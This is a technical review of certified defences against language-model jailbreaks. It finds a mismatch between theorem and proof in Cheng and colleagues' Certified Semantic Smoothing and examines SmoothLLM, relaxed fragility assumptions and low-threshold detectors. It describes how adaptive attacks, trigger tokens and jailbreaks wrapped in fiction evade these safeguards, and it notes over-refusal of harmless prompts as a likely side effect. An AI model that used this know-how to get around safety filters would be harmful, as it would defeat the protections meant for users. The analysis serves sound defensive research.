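Cheng and colleagues call their method Certified Semantic Smoothing. It hides tokens only in the user's message and takes a vote between refusal and compliance. An ordinary chat model gives erratic answers when half of a message is missing, so they fine-tuned theirs on ablated prompts. For each training prompt they picked a retention rate at random, hid the other tokens and adjusted the model to reduce

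−log P(correct label | ablated prompt)

averaged over prompts, rates and subsets. This quantity is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability falls. The aim is for the model to infer the purpose of a request from whichever words remain.

They used 416 prompts for the tuning, which is 80% of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. They tested the result on the remaining AdvBench prompts and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. They calculated the certificates using 100,000 samples and an α of 0.001.

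### A theorem that doesn't match its proof

The proof reaches the same margin condition as Levine and Feizi and Jia and colleagues:

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P0)

The proof's last line claims that this is the inequality in the theorem. But the theorem reads

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P0

which asks for a margin smaller by exactly 1. The weaker condition also appears in the description of the method and in the algorithm that calculates the radius. A later proposition about low retention rates uses the correct one.

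A counterexample shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose that each copy keeps 70% of the message and that the model refuses a harmful request unless the copy contains a particular trigger token, which makes it comply. The original request doesn't contain the trigger, so p_A is 1 and p_B is 0. For one changed token, P0 is 0.3, so the printed condition requires a margin above 0.4. The actual margin is 1, so the request is certified. If an attacker replaces any one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the share of refusals falls from 1 to 0.3. The smoothed classifier then complies, although the certificate ruled this out. The proved condition would have required a margin above 1.4, but the margin can't exceed 1.

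Cheng and colleagues describe nearly the same classifier themselves. To argue that nobody can improve on their bound, they imagine a model with a hidden trigger. They correctly calculate that the attack moves a share 1 − P0 of the votes, but they don't check that result against the printed theorem.

With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the printed condition simplifies to p_A > Δ. An attack can lower the share of refusals to p_A − Δ, so the condition guarantees only that some refusals remain, while a majority vote needs more than half.

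The table compares the median radii in the paper with the largest radius that each condition could give any prompt. The last two columns are calculated for a very long message and a sample of 100,000 copies that all get the same label, which puts the lower limit on p_A at 0.99993. Shorter messages and split votes can only reduce the radius.

| Share of message kept | Reported median radius | Maximum, printed condition | Maximum, proved condition |
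|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 42 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 40% | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every reported median is above the proved maximum. In the rows for 50%, 60% and 70%, the medians are also above what the printed condition allows, so the wrong inequality can't be the only problem. Elsewhere the paper gives an average radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of tokens kept, about twice the largest radius the printed condition allows for any prompt. With 90% kept, it reports that 12.8% of prompts have a certificate against five changes, but the printed condition allows at most four.

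A corrected certificate might still cover a few changes at the lowest retention rate. If the printed algorithm did produce the median of 28 with 10% of tokens kept, a typical 100-token message had a vote share of about 0.97, and the proved condition would certify five changes. But at that rate, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was only 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when 70% were kept. Answering from the full message would avoid this loss, but the certificate wouldn't cover the answer.

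No correction, reply or independent replication appears to have come out by October 2026. Anyone who repairs the theorem would also have to remove insertions and deletions from the threat model, since the proof doesn't cover them, and stop calling a result that rests on random samples "deterministic".

### What the attack tests measured

The tests against real attacks don't use the theorem, so its error doesn't affect them. Three automated attacks, GCG, TAP and AutoDAN, succeeded against the undefended model 84.2%, 68.9% and 72.1% of the time. With Certified Semantic Smoothing keeping 70% of the tokens, they succeeded 1.2%, 0.8% and 1.5% of the time. The rates for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that scrambles characters, were 3.5%, 4.1% and 8.2%. On a set of 100 requests, the difference between 1.2% and 3.5% is about two requests.

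These results don't separate the effect of voting from the effect of fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues report no figures for the fine-tuned model on complete prompts, and training on 416 harmful requests could block many attacks by itself. They also don't say whether the attacks targeted the whole voting system or only the original model.

This second point can change a result completely, as experiments by Chen and colleagues show. They protected Llama-3 with a filter that rejects unusual-looking text and ran their strongest attack on 50 harmful requests. The protected model refused every request when the attack was designed for the undefended model, but none when it was designed for the model and filter together. With random masking as the defence, refusals fell only from 100% to 80%. Chen and colleagues warn against trusting the 80%, because randomness can hinder the search for a successful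 attack without making such attacks any rarer. They expect the true figure to be much lower, because the 20 tokens that their attacker may add are enough to change what a request means.

The claim that the defence preserves usefulness is also hard to assess. Cheng and colleagues define "benign accuracy" as accuracy on MMLU, and report 94.1% with 70% of the tokens kept, compared with 96.5% for the original model. But in another table they report MMLU accuracy of 67.9% at the same setting. The two figures probably measure different things. Neither shows how often the tuned model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and such refusals are the most likely side effect of this training.

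The reported time of 1.95 seconds per prompt can't include the 100,000 samples used for the certificates, because that would require running a model with eight billion parameters more than 50,000 times a second. A deployed system that used far fewer samples would have a less reliable vote than the certified one.

Cheng and colleagues also credit SmoothLLM with an average certified radius of about four tokens and say that their own method certifies 64.3 percentage points more prompts against five changes. SmoothLLM's guarantee isn't expressed as a number of tokens, so it is unclear what this comparison measures. In their discussion, they also misread their own table, giving SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10 tokens. The table lists a certified accuracy of 62.1%, a radius of 4.2 tokens and a running time of 2.10 seconds.

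### SmoothLLM assumes that attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM also votes over randomly altered copies of a prompt, but it replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy with random ones instead of hiding parts of the text. The model answers every copy, a classifier labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer whose label matches the majority.

The guarantee in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) covers prompts made up of a harmful request and an adversarial suffix, a string added at the end to get past the model's safety training. It assumes that the attack fails whenever at least a certain number of the suffix's characters change. The paper calls this number k and such a suffix k-unstable. Here the threshold is t, because k already stands for the number of tokens kept.

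Suppose that the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and that the defender alters M characters in each copy. The probability that exactly i of the altered characters fall in the suffix is

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

This is the hypergeometric distribution again, but the defender now chooses the positions to change. The token ablation certificate depends on the number of copies that show none of the positions the attacker changed, while the SmoothLLM guarantee depends on the number in which at least t of the positions the defender changed belong to the attacker's text. Summing the probabilities for i = t and above gives the chance that a single copy defeats the attack, apart from a correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that at least half of the copies defeat it.

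Both calculations are correct, but only the second depends on an assumption about how the attack works. Ablation needs none because a copy without any changed token is the same before and after the attack. A copy with t damaged characters defeats the attack only if the attack is that fragile, and nothing in the method ensures this. *SmoothLLM* presents this fragility as a "simplifying assumption" supported by experiments. In those experiments, altering 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% for two of the three kinds of damage, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) recount in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

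### Replacing "always fails" with "usually fails"

Tests on two chat models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, contradict the strict assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, attacked both with prompts based on 500 harmful requests and altered increasing numbers of characters. The success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly chosen characters, they fitted the curve

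success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

where i is the number of altered characters. When they altered a block of adjacent characters instead, the rate fell more slowly and levelled off at about 4%. PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to reword the request, was generally harder to disrupt than GCG. Its prompts rely on meaning, which survives a few misspellings.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a copy with at least t altered characters in the suffix leads to a jailbreak with probability at most ε. They call such a suffix (k, ε)-unstable, where k is their symbol for t. Setting ε = 0 gives the original assumption, that such a copy never leads to a jailbreak. The probability that the attack fails on one copy is then at least (1 − ε) times the hypergeometric probability that at least t suffix characters are altered.

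In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six characters, so t is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defender alters 24. The chance that at least six of the 24 fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so a single copy has at least a 92.9% chance of defeating the attack. They suggest ten copies, but by the same formula three would be enough, because at least two of the three would defeat the attack 98.6% of the time.

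The formula treats the copies as independent trials with the same chance of success for every attack, but the 5% is an average over many prompts. It could mean that each altered copy of any attack has a 5% chance of working, or that 5% of the attacks work on every copy and the rest never work. In the second case, no number of copies would stop more than 95% of the attacks. The curve levels off, which suggests that some attacks survive heavy damage.

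The fitted curve also starts at only about 30% with no characters altered, so most of the prompts seem never to have worked on Llama 2. With six characters altered, the rate is 4.4%, roughly 14% of the starting rate. An ε of 14% may therefore be more realistic than 5% for attacks that already work, which are the ones a defender needs to stop.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend refitting the curve for each model and type of attack, and they assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. The result is therefore a forecast based on known attacks. It can help an operator choose settings, but it doesn't cover an attack designed to survive altered characters.

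### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks have no fragile suffix. Pratap and colleagues tested 100 publicly circulating prompts that hide a harmful request in fluent text, such as a fictional scenario. They used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and six defences. Nearly the whole text of such a prompt is the attack, and stopping it would require changing more characters than SmoothLLM alters, so SmoothLLM's formula guarantees nothing. In one of their case studies, altering characters even increased the attacks' success rate.

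Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens and checks what remains, did no better. The attack success rate stayed the same however many tokens the defence deleted, because no deletion turned the prompt back into a plain harmful request. Self-denoising, in which the model repairs masked text before classifying it, has no certificate against jailbreaks, since its published certificates cover only the classification of news topics and film reviews.

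The proof remains true, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that wraps a short request in a paragraph of fiction, because the jailbreak differs from the request in far more tokens than any certified radius allows. The smoothed classifier may still refuse such a prompt, but only if the base model recognises the harm from fragments of the story. Pratap and colleagues used this kind of prompt, but they didn't test token ablation.

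### Certificates for a very sensitive detector

Chen and colleagues obtained valid certificates against jailbreaks by replacing the majority vote with a much lower threshold, τ. They use a language model as a detector, instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful, and run it on many randomly altered copies of the prompt. The system flags the prompt if the share of copies judged harmful reaches τ, which they set at 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000.

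When the defender masks each token independently, the certificate requires

p_A − Δ ≥ τ

where p_A is the share of "harmful" verdicts on the original prompt. This is almost the condition that Cheng and colleagues printed by mistake, p_A > Δ. It's wrong for a majority vote, but it's right for a filter that blocks a prompt when even a tiny share of the copies look harmful. Delattre and colleagues, whose filter also has a low threshold, note that it gives larger radii at the price of weaker confidence.

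Chen and colleagues randomly masked or replaced 10% of the tokens in a million copies of each of 50 AdvBench requests. At a confidence level of 99%, they certified the following average radii.

| Way of altering the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
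| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The last row comes from applying random replacement to characters instead of tokens. This gives a worst-case certificate for SmoothLLM's way of altering text without assuming that attacks are fragile, but only against changes to about two to four characters. Like the other rows, it covers replacements but not insertions or deletions.

The radii were larger when the attacker could change only the later part of the prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens visible in every copy, assumed the attacker couldn't alter them, and added padding where a suffix might go. The next table shows the results for masking with Llama-3. The last column shows the calculated maximum for a detector that flags every copy.

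| Tokens masked | Average certified radius | Maximum for any detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 14 |

The averages are close to the maximum because the first ten tokens usually reveal what a short request is about. If the defender masks everything after them, the radius becomes infinite, since no change after the tenth token can reach the detector. Chen and colleagues call this misleading because a few added words can change the meaning of a request without reaching the detector.

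All these certificates depend on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius with 10% of the tokens masked or replaced fell to zero. For masking, this follows from the formula. With 90% of the tokens visible, changing one token can affect 90% of the copies, so even a unanimous verdict is guaranteed to keep only 10% of its votes.

A harmless prompt is blocked if the detector misjudges even one copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. They acknowledge that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. Prompts on other subjects might set off the filter more often.

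The threshold also means that the filter needs a lot of computation. If an attack has reduced the share of "harmful" verdicts to just above τ, the system would need to sample about 150,000 copies to have a 99.9% chance of getting even one such verdict, and that assumes one is enough to block the prompt. Sampling fewer would save time, but some prompts that the certificate covers would get through.

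### How few words make a request harmful

The certified radii are small partly because harmful requests are short and only a few words make them harmful. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose content must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, removing those two pieces of information makes it harmless, so K is 2.

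An ideal judge must change its verdict once those K tokens are gone. Its "harmful" verdict can therefore stay constant only for changes of up to

K − 1

tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for each of the 50 requests, and the average limit was 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's certified average of about 2 is close to this limit, so a better proof could add little for these requests without forcing the filter to flag harmless text.

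A detector can exceed the limit if it disagrees with the ideal judge. For example, a detector that flags every prompt has the largest possible radius for all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the limit only to detectors that stop flagging a request once the harmful content is gone.

Random masking imposes a limit of its own, because it sometimes hides all K tokens at once. If each token is masked with probability q, this happens in a share q^K of the copies, and a detector that reads them correctly won't flag those. So p_A is at most 1 − q^K. Changing r tokens can remove a further 1 − q^r of the votes, which leaves a guaranteed share of at most

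q^r − q^K

With a threshold near zero, r can be as high as K − 1 as long as K is small. A majority vote is much harder to certify because it needs this share to exceed one half. For one changed token and K = 3, the share peaks at 0.385, when the defender masks about 58% of the tokens. By this calculation, a majority vote with independent masking can certify one change only if K is at least 5. The average K in Chen and colleagues' sample is about 3.1.

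For a typical AdvBench request, a majority vote can't certify a refusal against even one changed token unless the model also refuses ablated copies that no longer show anything harmful. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning could produce this behaviour because it trains the model to refuse harmful requests whose key words are hidden. The votes for refusal would then be nearly unanimous, but the model would also refuse a harmless message if ablation left the same words visible.

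Longer requests can have larger radii if they contain more evidence of harm. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each request up to five times, although real long prompts rarely repeat their purpose that often. The average limit from meaning rose from 2.12 to 14.60 tokens, because an attacker would have to remove the harmful content from every repetition. With 25% of the tokens masked, the certified average rose only from 1.44 to 6.84. By the same calculation as before, no detector can get a radius above 7 at that masking rate and threshold. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise that treats every token alike, and suggest hiding important words less often. That would require a new proof, because changing a word could also change how often it is hidden.

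The limit set by meaning also applies to Cheng and colleagues' claim. If 10% of the tokens are kept, a message needs at least 32 tokens for even one ablated copy to contain none of the 28 changed tokens. In a 40-token request, 28 changes replace 70% of the text, enough to turn a request for malware into a question about gardening. A valid certificate for 28 changes would guarantee that the model also refuses the gardening question.
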